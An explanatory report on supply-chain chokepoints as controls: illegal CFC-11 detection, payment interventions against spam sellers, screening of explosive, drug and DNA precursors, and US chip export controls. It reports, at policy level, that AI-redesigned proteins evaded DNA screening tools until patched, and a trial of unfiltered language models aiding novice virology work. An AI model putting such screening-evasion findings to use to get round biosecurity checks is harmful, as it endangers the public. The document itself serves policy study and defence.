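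The yearly change is negative when the gas is declining. If the decline slows while the rate of destruction stays the same, emissions must have risen. Air samples from remote stations showed that the gas declined steadily from 2002 to 2012, and that the decline then slowed by about half. Montzka and colleagues calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter.

A change in atmospheric circulation could have produced part of the pattern. But the gap between northern and southern concentrations had also widened. Air takes about a year to mix between the hemispheres, so the wider gap suggested a new source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 tended to rise with other industrial gases in air arriving from eastern Asia. Old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain such a large increase, so Montzka and colleagues thought somebody had probably started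 making CFC-11 again.

Remote stations can measure the global total but are too far away to locate a factory. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and on a Japanese island, which are close enough to detect individual plumes, and combined the readings with wind models. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest may have come from regions without a suitable station nearby.

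Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had contacted Chinese foam makers, many of whom said that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. Safe substitutes existed, but factories that didn't expect an inspection had little reason to pay more for them. The Chinese authorities then inspected foam factories and closed illegal production sites. Two studies in 2021 found that annual global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes by 2019, roughly to their level before the increase, and that emissions from eastern China had also dropped back. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, although the measurements can't separate their effects.

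A control therefore needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the people it regulates. The problem didn't show up in official production figures because illegal plants don't report their output. The tests also need to be repeated as an industry changes. CFCs passed the concentration test in the 1980s because production was concentrated in a few large companies, but by the 2010s small plants could make them secretly.

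Even with good measurements, about six years passed between the start of the increase and its publication. CFC-11 was also an easy case, because the gas escapes and stays for decades in air that anyone can sample. By contrast, enriched uranium in a sealed store releases almost nothing that a distant station could detect. Monitoring also requires someone to keep paying for the stations. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

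### From a spam message to a bank

Sellers of counterfeit watches, unlicensed medicines and pirated software depend on services rather than a material. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues tried to find out which of those services was hardest to replace. Most earlier work on spam had concentrated on filtering messages, but they followed the whole sale, from the link in an email to the parcel.

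One message from their collection advertised Viagra and was sent by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The link used a Russian domain name, a server in China directed traffic for that name, and the shop was on a machine in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

Levchenko and colleagues gathered nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010. A program visited the sites and grouped those with similar pages, so the team could work out which sales organisation was behind each one. These organisations, called affiliate programs, run the shops and handle payment, while independent spammers earn commission by bringing in customers. The team then placed over a hundred orders, using a different prepaid Visa card for each, and had the card issuer tell them which bank received the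 money. To stay within the law, they ordered only non-prescription pharmacy products and software they already had a licence for.

The team obtained bank details for 76 purchases, which involved only 13 banks. Three of the banks handled payments for over 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. This percentage is weighted by spam volume, not sales, so a program that advertised heavily but sold little would count for too much. The team also had to assume that all shops in a program used the same bank, although it found only two exceptions among its purchases.

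Market share alone would have suggested other targets too. One Russian company had registered almost 40 per cent of the advertised domain names. But there were about 900 accredited registrars for the main internet domains, and a new name could cost less than a dollar. Hosting was easier still to replace, with thousands of providers and millions of hijacked computers available. Levchenko and colleagues judged each possible intervention by its cost to the seller:

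cost to the seller = cost of a replacement + revenue lost while finding it

Banks were hard to replace. Thousands could take card payments, but few would knowingly accept such risky customers. Opening an account took days or weeks, and even middlemen who advertised ready-made shell companies needed at least five days. When the team placed more orders over the next four months, many programs had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list.

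The team considered pressuring the sellers' banks, but expected this to be slow, and the sales weren't clearly illegal in those banks' countries. They preferred that American banks refuse certain kinds of card payment to a short list of foreign banks. A few test purchases would be enough to update the list faster than sellers could open new accounts. American card issuers had already done something similar with online gambling.

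### What happened when the accounts closed

Brand owners and card networks soon tried a version of this. A software or drug company would buy a counterfeit of its own product online and complain to Visa or MasterCard, which would identify the seller's bank and threaten that bank with fines. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the results in *Priceless*. Some of them had helped propose the idea, so they were partly testing their own prediction.

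The researchers attempted 676 purchases from 25 pharmacy programs and 15 software programs over two years, and 429 went through. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints. Whenever a merchant account dropped out of use, they checked the result of the next attempted purchase from the same program.

| Next purchase after an account dropped out of use | Pharmacy, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacy, after complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, after complaint (16) |
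|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks. But pharmacy sellers were no more likely to stop taking payments after a complaint than when an account closed for some other reason. For software sellers the share that stopped was about twice as high, although this is based on six accounts out of sixteen. Changing banks could still cost a seller money, because banks commonly withhold 10 per cent of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months. A seller who lost an account could forfeit that money, sometimes more than $1 million.

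The software campaign probably did more than the table suggests. One large manufacturer complained about every program and then about each new account, so a bank that took on one of these sellers could expect a complaint almost at once. In November 2011 the operators of OEMPay, a program that sold software, told affiliates they were closing it while they looked for a new bank. Soon afterwards a participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that all such programs had closed. A Latvian bank that served several software sellers also collapsed that month for unrelated reasons, so the complaints were not the only cause of the disruption.

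Only the owner of a brand could complain about it, so some sellers adapted by changing what they sold. Two software programs stopped selling the complaining manufacturer's products and kept their accounts. Pharmacies began to offer generic drugs instead of brands, which might end a trademark dispute but would not make the pills any safer.

Some pharmacies tried to keep out test buyers by phoning new customers or asking for identity documents. This also drove away real customers, and one affiliate reported that only about 10 per cent of orders were going through. Software sellers who tried PayPal or Bitcoin apparently had little success. Buyers were used to paying by card, and sellers who could no longer accept cards lost most of their customers.

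Disguised payments were a more serious problem for the card networks. Each payment carries a code for the type of business, and in 2010 nearly 90 per cent of the pharmacy payments had the right one. After Visa classified pharmacy codes as high-risk, almost half of the payments had false codes, and later nearly 70 per cent did, with drugs coded as groceries or cosmetics. One software seller ran its payments through a Spanish car-rental firm. Visa's change made unlicensed pharmacies harder to find in the card networks' own records, so test purchases became more important.

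McCoy and colleagues concluded that closing accounts "here and there" only raises sellers' costs, and that shutting down a trade takes persistence. This resembles the Enemy Objectives Unit's case for repeated raids on ball-bearing plants. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that payment intervention also limited services that knock websites offline for a fee and made it riskier for them to accept payments.

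### Private gatekeepers and due process

CFC makers and banks were both good points of control because few others could do their job at short notice. In both cases somebody checked compliance without relying on the sellers, by sampling the air for CFCs or by buying the goods that the banks handled payments for. But governments had agreed to the Montreal Protocol and could negotiate exemptions, for example for asthma inhalers, whereas a card network can cut off a business under its own contract, based on a complaint, without a court deciding whether the business has broken the law.

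This power can reach lawful activity. In December 2010 Visa and MasterCard stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing American diplomatic cables but had not been convicted of anything. More than two years later, in 2013, Iceland's Supreme Court ruled that the local card company, Valitor, had to reopen the account through which WikiLeaks received donations.

Officials may also use a private gatekeeper to do what the law doesn't let them do directly. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, pressed Visa and MasterCard to stop serving Backpage, a website whose adult advertisements he linked to sex trafficking. Both companies complied within days. A federal appeals court held that Dart had violated the right to free speech by threatening the companies instead of taking Backpage to court. In 2018 federal authorities seized the site, and its chief executive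 pleaded guilty to conspiracy and money laundering. Dart's suspicions had a basis, but the card companies couldn't separate the criminal advertisements from the lawful ones, so the lawful ones lost their means of payment too.

The objection is strongest where the gatekeeper has few rivals, which is also where the control works best. A business cut off by both major card networks loses most of its customers because it has no comparable network to turn to. Gatekeepers also have little reason to defend a client, since a bank values its standing with Visa far more than one small merchant's fees.

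Sastry and colleagues recommend limiting controls on compute to risks that justify acting in advance, periodically reviewing the list of controlled items, and adding substantive and procedural safeguards. For payments, such safeguards could mean telling the seller what the complaint is, allowing an appeal to someone outside the card network, and returning any money the bank has kept if the complaint fails. Notice before a suspension would give a counterfeiter time to open another account, so the network might have to suspend payments first, with the appeal heard within days.

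## Screening inputs that many people buy lawfully

Visa could trace a counterfeiter's bank by buying from the counterfeiter, because the seller was breaking the rules. Most sellers of dual-use inputs such as fertiliser, cold medicine and laboratory DNA are honest, and so are nearly all their customers, so a control has to identify the dangerous customers. These are so rare that even a very accurate check will flag mostly innocent people.

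### Ten harmful orders in a million

Suppose sellers receive 1,000,000 orders a year and ten of them are harmful. A check catches 99 per cent of the harmful orders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. On average, it will flag about ten harmful orders and about 10,000 lawful ones, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

Let p be the fraction of orders that are harmful, s the fraction of harmful orders the check catches, and f the fraction of lawful orders it wrongly flags. Then:

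share of flags that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When very few orders are harmful (p is tiny), the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on f, the rate at which lawful orders are flagged. Raising s, the share of harmful orders caught, from 99 to 100 per cent would catch one more harmful order every ten years and barely change the reviewers' workload. Cutting f from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce false alarms to about 1,000 a year and make roughly one flag in a hundred correct.

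Sellers can also check fewer orders. If a short list of products accounts for 10,000 of the million orders but includes all ten harmful ones, the same check produces only about 100 false alarms, and one flag in eleven is correct. Sellers who check all million orders can get a similar improvement by reviewing the flagged ones a second time. If reviewers clear 99 per cent of the false alarms and keep 95 per cent of the harmful orders, about 100 lawful orders and 9.4 harmful ones remain flagged. Reviewers would wrongly clear about one harmful order every two years. At half an hour each, the roughly 10,000 reviews a year would occupy about three people full time.

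The harm to lawful customers depends on what a flag leads to. Asking 10,000 customers what they need a product for is a nuisance, but refusing to serve them could stop a lot of farming or medical research. A government can therefore accept many false alarms if the first response to a flag is to ask the customer about the purchase.

The example assumes that somebody knows how many orders were harmful. In practice, a seller rarely learns about the harmful orders it missed, so it can't measure s from its own records, though it can estimate s with test orders. The example also leaves out people who never place an order because they expect a check. Deterring them is a benefit of screening that a count of flags doesn't include.

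### Closing two suppliers of methamphetamine precursors

Drug regulators have sometimes acted against wholesalers instead of trying to sort lawful customers from unlawful ones. Ephedrine treats asthma and congestion, but it is also a precursor of methamphetamine. American distributors of some ephedrine products were once exempt from keeping sales records. Congress ended the exemption and let the Drug Enforcement Administration revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the agency shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors for the illegal market.

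Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled afterwards and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, admissions for treatment by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. Arrests for methamphetamine felonies also halved, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

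The market recovered quickly, with the price back at its old level within four months and purity, admissions and arrests close to theirs within eighteen. Because the closures were large and sudden, they provide better evidence than most drug policies do. A slow change in fashion or treatment could hardly have cut purity so far in a few months. The closures benefited health, but they only delayed the harm, because producers found other sources.

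American states later limited pharmacy sales of medicines containing methamphetamine precursors. Because states adopted these laws at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, could compare states with and without them. They estimated that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent, but found no evidence that consumption of the drug changed. The most likely explanation is that the closed laboratories were small and larger producers elsewhere replaced their output. Even so, people living nearby benefit from having fewer laboratories.

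Restricting small producers can also change who runs the trade. Small-scale cooks were making most Czech methamphetamine when the government restricted its precursors. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organised crime became more involved after the restrictions and that non-fatal poisonings did not clearly improve. In the formula for harm removed, displacement was high, and the replacement route may have been worse for the country.

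Of 37 precursor controls evaluated in studies published between 2003 and 2023, 14 were effective. Their effects lasted from a few months to seven years. The other 23 failed for one of three reasons: the control covered a chemical that producers weren't using, it targeted small operations, or suppliers switched to new sources or routes. Nearly all this evidence concerns methamphetamine, and most of it comes from the United States, so it is an unreliable guide to other drugs.

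### Did fentanyl run short?

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, has caused most of the recent overdose deaths in the United States. Criminal groups in Mexico make much of the American supply with precursors from China. Overdose deaths from all drugs fell from about 110,000 a year in June 2023 to about 72,000 a year in August 2025, a decline few people had expected.

Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, proposed that fentanyl had become scarce. They looked for indirect signs because traffickers do not publish sales figures. Sellers who are short of a drug often dilute it and keep the price the same. Petrova (2026), in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*, reported that the average purity of fentanyl powder seized by police fell from roughly 25 per cent in early 2023 to about 11 per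 cent at the end of 2024. The number of seizures fell by 37 per cent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024.

Fentanyl users noticed the shortage too. In *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, Vangelov and Reuter counted the threads that mentioned a "drought" in a fentanyl forum on Reddit, a discussion website. They found 18 of 13,682 threads from January 2020 to June 2023, or about one in 760, and 143 of 3,993 from July 2023 to October 2024, or about one in 28. The true increase may have been larger because, according to Petrova, moderators banned posts about shortages for part of that time.

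Opioid deaths in Canada also began to fall in the third quarter of 2023. Canadian traffickers mostly import precursors and make fentanyl themselves, so a fight between Mexican cartels or a tighter American border should have had little effect on them. But producers in Canada and Mexico both depend on chemicals from China, and a shortage of those chemicals would explain why deaths fell in Canada as well as the United States.

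The evidence that the Chinese government caused the shortage is weaker. The American and Chinese presidents agreed to cooperate against precursor sellers in November 2023, and China then arrested about 300 people and moved to restrict some 55 more substances. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026) notes that deaths had started falling months earlier. Keith Humphreys, who co-wrote the study, thinks the crackdown may have begun before the announcement. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, doubts this, because relations were tense at the time and Beijing would have wanted credit for any enforcement.

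China's embassy in Washington says the government closed 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025. But an employee of one Chinese manufacturer told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the company could still sell controlled chemicals to foreign customers without much trouble. The DEA reported that many Mexican producers had difficulty getting key precursors during 2024. This is evidence that difficulty getting the chemicals helped prolong the shortage, but it doesn't show what started it.

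Other explanations concern the people who take the drug. Peter Reuter, who co-wrote the study, later reviewed several of them with a colleague in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (Midgette and Reuter, 2026). They doubted that naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses, could account for such a large fall. Naloxone went on sale without a prescription in March 2023, but an early study found that only about 9 per cent of pharmacies stocked it. Canada had made the same change seven years earlier without a similar drop at the time. Prescriptions of buprenorphine, a treatment for addiction, hardly changed.

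They took the spread of xylazine more seriously. Dealers mix this animal tranquilliser with fentanyl, and it can cause severe skin wounds. In interviews with 52 people in two cities, 46 said they had responded by using less, taking the drug another way or giving it up. Xylazine also spread from east to west, as the fall in deaths did. It may therefore have saved some lives by frightening people, although the evidence comes mostly from interviews.

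The pandemic may also have inflated the peak from which overdose deaths fell. Stobbe (2026) reports in *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* that Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal of the University of Pittsburgh found surges in overdose deaths after each round of government stimulus payments. Burke and Jalal had earlier shown that American overdose deaths grew along a steady exponential curve for decades, and they regard much of the recent fall as a return to that curve. However, Friedman, Palamar and colleagues (2026) found in *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve* that deaths in 2024 were well below the curve. Burke and Jalal might answer that the pandemic killed many of the people most at risk, leaving fewer to die in the years after.

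Deaths that didn't involve fentanyl have stayed at about 21,000 to 22,000 a year since 2018, so whatever changed was specific to fentanyl or the way people used it. A fentanyl shortage fits this pattern better than most of the rival explanations do. The supply shock probably saved many lives, but nobody yet knows how much of the fall in deaths it caused, and Midgette and Reuter still call the decline "largely a puzzle".

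How long the benefit lasts will depend on substitutes. A critic of drug prohibition notes in a Cato Institute commentary that precursors also come from India and Myanmar, and that producers can switch to nitazenes, opioids that need different precursors. Officials may be slow to notice such a switch. In 2017 the DEA stopped giving outside researchers its detailed data on drug prices and purity, leaving them with nothing as dependable as the air samples that revealed illegal CFC-11.

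### Restricting who can buy explosive precursors

Many chemicals that can go into a homemade bomb are also ingredients of ordinary household, garden and industrial products. Controlling all of them would flood the authorities with false alarms, so regulators must first choose which ones to control. The US Department of Homeland Security asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to help with this choice. *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (National Academies, 2018) ranked precursor chemicals by how useful they are for making explosives and how bomb-makers have used them, then sorted them into Groups A, B and C. The ten chemicals in Group A posed the greatest current threat, according to Medical Xpress (2017).

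Such a ranking is a rough estimate of risk share, and it shortens the list of products to check. It also goes out of date when attackers change their methods, and the committee wanted officials to keep reviewing the threat. The committee then traced the chemicals through American supply chains to find where a malicious buyer might obtain them. It found a substantial vulnerability in retail sales, especially online, which federal rules had mostly not covered, according to *Greater oversight of precursor chemicals at retail level needed to reduce threat* (2017).

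The National Academies compared the security benefits of possible retail controls with their economic and other costs. The main choices are a ban on sales to the public, a licence for each buyer, and a register of sales. They differ mainly in who does the sorting:

- A ban spares the shop most of the work by excluding everyone without a professional need, including harmless hobbyists.
- A licence moves the work to a public authority, which can check a person's background once instead of at every sale.
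- A register lets everyone buy and helps the police afterwards, so it prevents an attack only if somebody examines the records in time or the buyer fears that they will.

The European Union combined these ideas in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which has applied since February 2021. It bars members of the public from buying, bringing in, possessing or using "restricted" precursors above set concentrations. They may buy a wider group of chemicals, but sellers must report suspicious transactions. National governments can license some exceptions. The European Commission lists countries' choices, which include a complete prohibition in Slovenia and a licensing system for four substances in Sweden.

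Businesses can still buy restricted chemicals if they can show a professional need. The seller has to check the customer's identity, trade and intended use of the product. Sellers and online marketplaces may refuse a suspicious order, and must report it to a national contact point within 24 hours. The contact points are open day and night, according to a European Parliament summary.

This design deals sensibly with the rarity of harmful orders. The ban removes many purchases that shops would otherwise have to judge, and a report to the police doesn't automatically harm an innocent customer. The design's weak point is the seller's judgement. A shop assistant may work for decades without meeting a would-be bomber, and has an obvious reason not to question paying customers. The Bucy task force had the same worry in 1976 about computer makers reporting their own buyers.

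It is harder to tell whether the rules prevent attacks. European Sources Online (2019) notes that the amount of explosives precursors on sale to the public fell under the previous (2013) regulation, so the rules did affect what shops sold. But bombings are too rare for a change in their number to prove much, and some would-be bombers may have turned to other weapons.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

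Laboratories routinely buy DNA by sending a company a sequence, the string of letters that describes the molecule they want. The company makes the DNA and posts it. Researchers use it to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and new crops. The fear is that somebody could order the genetic material of a dangerous virus, or the gene for a toxin, without needing a natural sample.

A company that screens its orders first uses software to compare the sequence with databases of genes from dangerous organisms, and a specialist examines any worrying match. The company also checks the customer's identity, employer and reason for ordering. It needs both checks because a match often has an innocent explanation. A vaccine laboratory may well need part of a dangerous virus, but the company should ask more questions if the same order comes from someone with no laboratory or research record.

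Unlike a pharmacy, a DNA company receives a full description of the product before making it, so it can use the order itself to help assess the risk. Companies can also share information about buyers they have refused, although privacy law and commercial rivalry make this difficult.

Many companies started screening voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, has said its members have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity. But buyers can avoid the members' screening by ordering from companies outside the group. If harmful buyers chose companies at random and screening caught 95 per cent of the orders they placed with members, the members would stop 76 per cent of the attempts. If half the harmful buyers deliberately went to companies outside the group, the figure would fall to 38 per cent. Companies that screen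 conscientiously also bear an expense that careless competitors avoid. Both problems are good reasons to make the rules compulsory.

The United States has promoted screening mainly through conditions on federal research funding. A framework issued by the White House in 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen, and it also covered makers of machines that synthesise DNA in a customer's own laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the office missed the deadline. Funding conditions give most large suppliers a reason to comply but don't bind a company whose customers use private money. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill that would legally require sellers to screen.

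The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, included duties to screen orders for dangerous sequences and check the customers behind them, but it needed the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments. Britain's government issued voluntary screening guidance for companies and researchers in October 2024. All three also have binding controls on exports of genetic material from listed pathogens, but these do little about sales within a country.

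Screening software looks for resemblance to known dangers, so it can miss dangerous sequences that don't resemble them closely enough. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI to redesign proteins of concern and tested whether screening tools still recognised the corresponding DNA. The tools missed some of the redesigned sequences, though the team did not make the proteins and so could not show how many would have been harmful. The researchers told the developers, whose software updates closed most of the gap. The study shows that screening companies have to keep updating their software, and that a regulator who tests a tool only once can't rely on the result for long.

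### If AI supplies the knowledge

AI systems might also explain laboratory work to people who couldn't otherwise do it. Some advocates of DNA screening argue that control of physical inputs will then matter more, because a chatbot can't supply the materials an experiment needs.

The arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose 1,000 people want to cause a biological disaster, one in ten can learn enough to try, and every attempt needs DNA from a supplier. Screening that blocks 90 per cent of attempts would stop 90 of the 100 and let 10 through. If AI raised the number who could try from 100 to 500, the same screening would stop 450 and let 50 through, five times as many in each case. DNA's share of the risk is 100 per cent both before and after the change. A government would then have more reason to screen, but less reason to rely on screening alone.

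The calculation assumes that a lack of information holds most people back. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, help beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the ordinary internet. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that companies add to block dangerous requests.

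The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that researchers commonly use as a tool. Participants received safety training but no scientific instruction. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference far too small to mean anything. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Its members also tended to get further through the intermediate steps of each task.

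After seeing these low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have reduced the chance of success somewhat, had no effect or increased it considerably. Because they chose this analysis after the trial, it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

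The way participants used the models helps explain the modest results. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for a task that involved assembling DNA. People in the AI group therefore asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to learn it from text. Over the weeks, the AI group lost confidence in the models, while people without them became more confident that AI would have helped.

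The five successes in the internet group may be the most interesting result for the claim about physical inputs. Those people had no AI or teacher, but they had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. Public information was therefore enough for a few beginners to complete these simplified tasks once someone had provided the equipment. This gives some support to controlling physical inputs, whatever AI adds. Most participants still failed, so practical skill remained a barrier even with the materials and information.

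The trial can't show how large the physical barrier is, because Hong and colleagues deliberately left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory. Participants didn't have to persuade a supplier to sell to them, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. An experiment on the value of DNA screening would have to compare people who faced a supplier's checks with people who didn't, using only harmless orders for safety.

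The trial could also easily have missed a moderate effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case, since newer systems built for biology make fewer of the errors that held the participants back.

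## Choosing a control step in the chip supply chain

Only a few companies design the chips that train leading AI systems, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. A government that wants to limit who gets these chips can therefore put pressure on the makers as well as the buyers. It still has to choose which of the many production steps to control, and the United States has now placed controls on most of them.

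### From design to data centre

A company such as Nvidia designs a chip with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a plan for billions of transistors into a layout. It also licenses ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as core intellectual property. Lin reports in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that American firms hold 96 per cent of the EDA software market and 52 per cent of the core intellectual property market. ARM, a British company with a Japanese owner, holds another 43 per cent of the latter. Developing equivalent software would probably take years, but a firm barred from obtaining it can keep using the copies it already has, and software is easier to move across borders than machines.

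A factory then builds the circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, by repeating a cycle many times. Its machines deposit a film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called resist, project the circuit pattern onto it through a stencil called a photomask, and etch away what isn't needed. The projection step is called lithography. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Each is about the size of a bus and costs around $150 million. ASML worked on EUV for about two decades before chipmakers used it in mass production in 2019, so a rival might need ten years or more to build its own machine, even knowing that the method works.

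An older generation of machines uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. ASML makes 91 per cent of the best DUV models, known as immersion scanners, and Nikon of Japan makes the rest. Materials come from a wider group of suppliers, though Japan and the United States together make 93 per cent of advanced photomasks. A factory can usually switch to a new material faster than it can replace a scanner, but it first has to test the material in its own process.

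TSMC, Samsung and Intel run the leading chip factories. A new factory takes several years to build and longer to reach a good yield (the share of chips that work). Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the processor. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins memory and processor, although a rival could probably add packaging lines faster than it could learn to make HBM. Companies such as Supermicro then build the chips into servers for data centres. Many firms can do this, so the step is poorly suited to denying anyone chips, though it is a good place to record where the chips go.

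### Tools with one or two makers

In 2021 Saif Khan, Alexander Mann and Dahlia Peterson of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) went through the chain step by step, comparing what each country could supply. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project, has since put industry data from about that year into an online map called the Supply Chain Explorer, which highlights inputs that few countries make. Lin used it to look beyond EUV and found several tools that rarely make the news:

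| Tool | What it does | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Resist-processing track | Coats wafers with resist | Screen and Tokyo Electron, Japan (96%) |
| Electrochemical coater | Deposits metal | Applied Materials and Lam Research, US (100%) |
| Rapid thermal processor | Heats wafers briefly | Applied Materials, Mattson and Veeco, US (90%) |
| Electron-beam writer | Draws patterns without a mask | JEOL and NuFlare, Japan (91%) |
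| Wafer bonder | Joins wafers | EV Group, Austria (83%); SUSS MicroTec, Germany (13%) |

On a route map, "and" joins most of these steps because production requires all of them, including coating and exposing the wafer. Cutting off one irreplaceable tool would be enough to block production, so a coating machine can be as good a target as a scanner. Market concentration is only a starting point for finding such a tool. Japan makes 88 per cent of wafer handlers, but the Explorer rates them as relatively simple, and China already makes some. Electron-beam writers are too slow for mass production. Rapid thermal processors are a better choice because they are used in several steps, and they were an early target of US controls.

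Officials who focus on a supplier's nationality can also overlook progress by companies in other countries. The Chinese company AMEC makes etching tools that TSMC has used on two advanced production lines, though not for the finest features. Officials can't be sure which tool a determined rival will fail to copy, so they have good reason to control several.

### Machines or finished chips

A control on finished chips limits a buyer's computing power the same year. But chips are small and valuable, and a smuggler can move hundreds of them by diverting a few pallets of servers. A lithography scanner is much harder to hide, and it usually needs its maker's engineers to install and maintain it. However, a control on these machines leaves existing factories running and only limits what they can produce later.

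Suppose a country imports 2 million AI chips a year and also buys enough chipmaking machines each year to raise its domestic output by 500,000 chips a year. A chip ban with 20 per cent leakage removes 1.6 million chips a year from the start. A perfectly enforced machine ban removes 500,000 in the first year, 1 million in the second and 2 million in the fourth. It removes more than the chip ban each year from the fourth year onwards, and more in total by the end of the sixth. The two controls also work better together, because a chip ban alone gives the country's own chipmakers a protected market, and a machine ban makes it harder for them to supply that market.

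The invented numbers do not account for stockpiling, and Chinese firms stockpiled machines. By early 2026 they had received about 343 ASML immersion scanners, according to an American research centre's count in *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026). About 270 were NXT:1980i scanners, which can make "7-nanometre" processors, a generation that leading factories introduced around 2018. China's share of ASML's immersion shipments rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to between 60 and 70 per cent from 2024 to early 2026.

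The same count includes an estimate that one NXT:1980i, with the right supporting equipment, could produce more than 100,000 chips a year as good as Huawei's Ascend 910C. At that rate, eight scanners could handle the 750,000 units of a newer chip that Huawei hopes to make in 2026. A shortage of scanners therefore can't be limiting Chinese output at 7 nanometres. The lack of EUV limits progress beyond 7 nanometres, because a DUV machine can print finer patterns only by exposing the wafer repeatedly, which costs more and spoils more chips.

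### From Huawei to rented computing power

American controls first targeted particular companies. Steinfeld's *Chips, China and Choke Points* recounts how the Commerce Department restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019 and to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in December 2020. Between those dates, it expanded the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to foreign goods made with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the expanded rule let Washington stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips in Taiwan.

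In October 2022 the Biden administration went from restricting individual Chinese companies to restricting China as a whole. Its rule came close to an embargo on technology for making advanced chips or supercomputers in China, and it barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories. Within days, US equipment makers stopped installing tools at those factories and withdrew their staff. The administration tightened the technical limits in October 2023. In December 2024 it added more than 140 organisations to the Entity List and extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and design software.

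American export controls on chipmaking machines needed support from the Netherlands and Japan, the two other countries that make scanners. The Dutch company ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China. Japan's new restrictions took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September, almost a year after the American rule. Both cover some immersion scanners, but Chinese chipmakers still imported about 179 of ASML's NXT:1980i immersion machines in 2024 and 2025. The Match Act, a bill now before Congress, would have US officials negotiate with allies over tighter limits and then impose controls on foreign companies directly.

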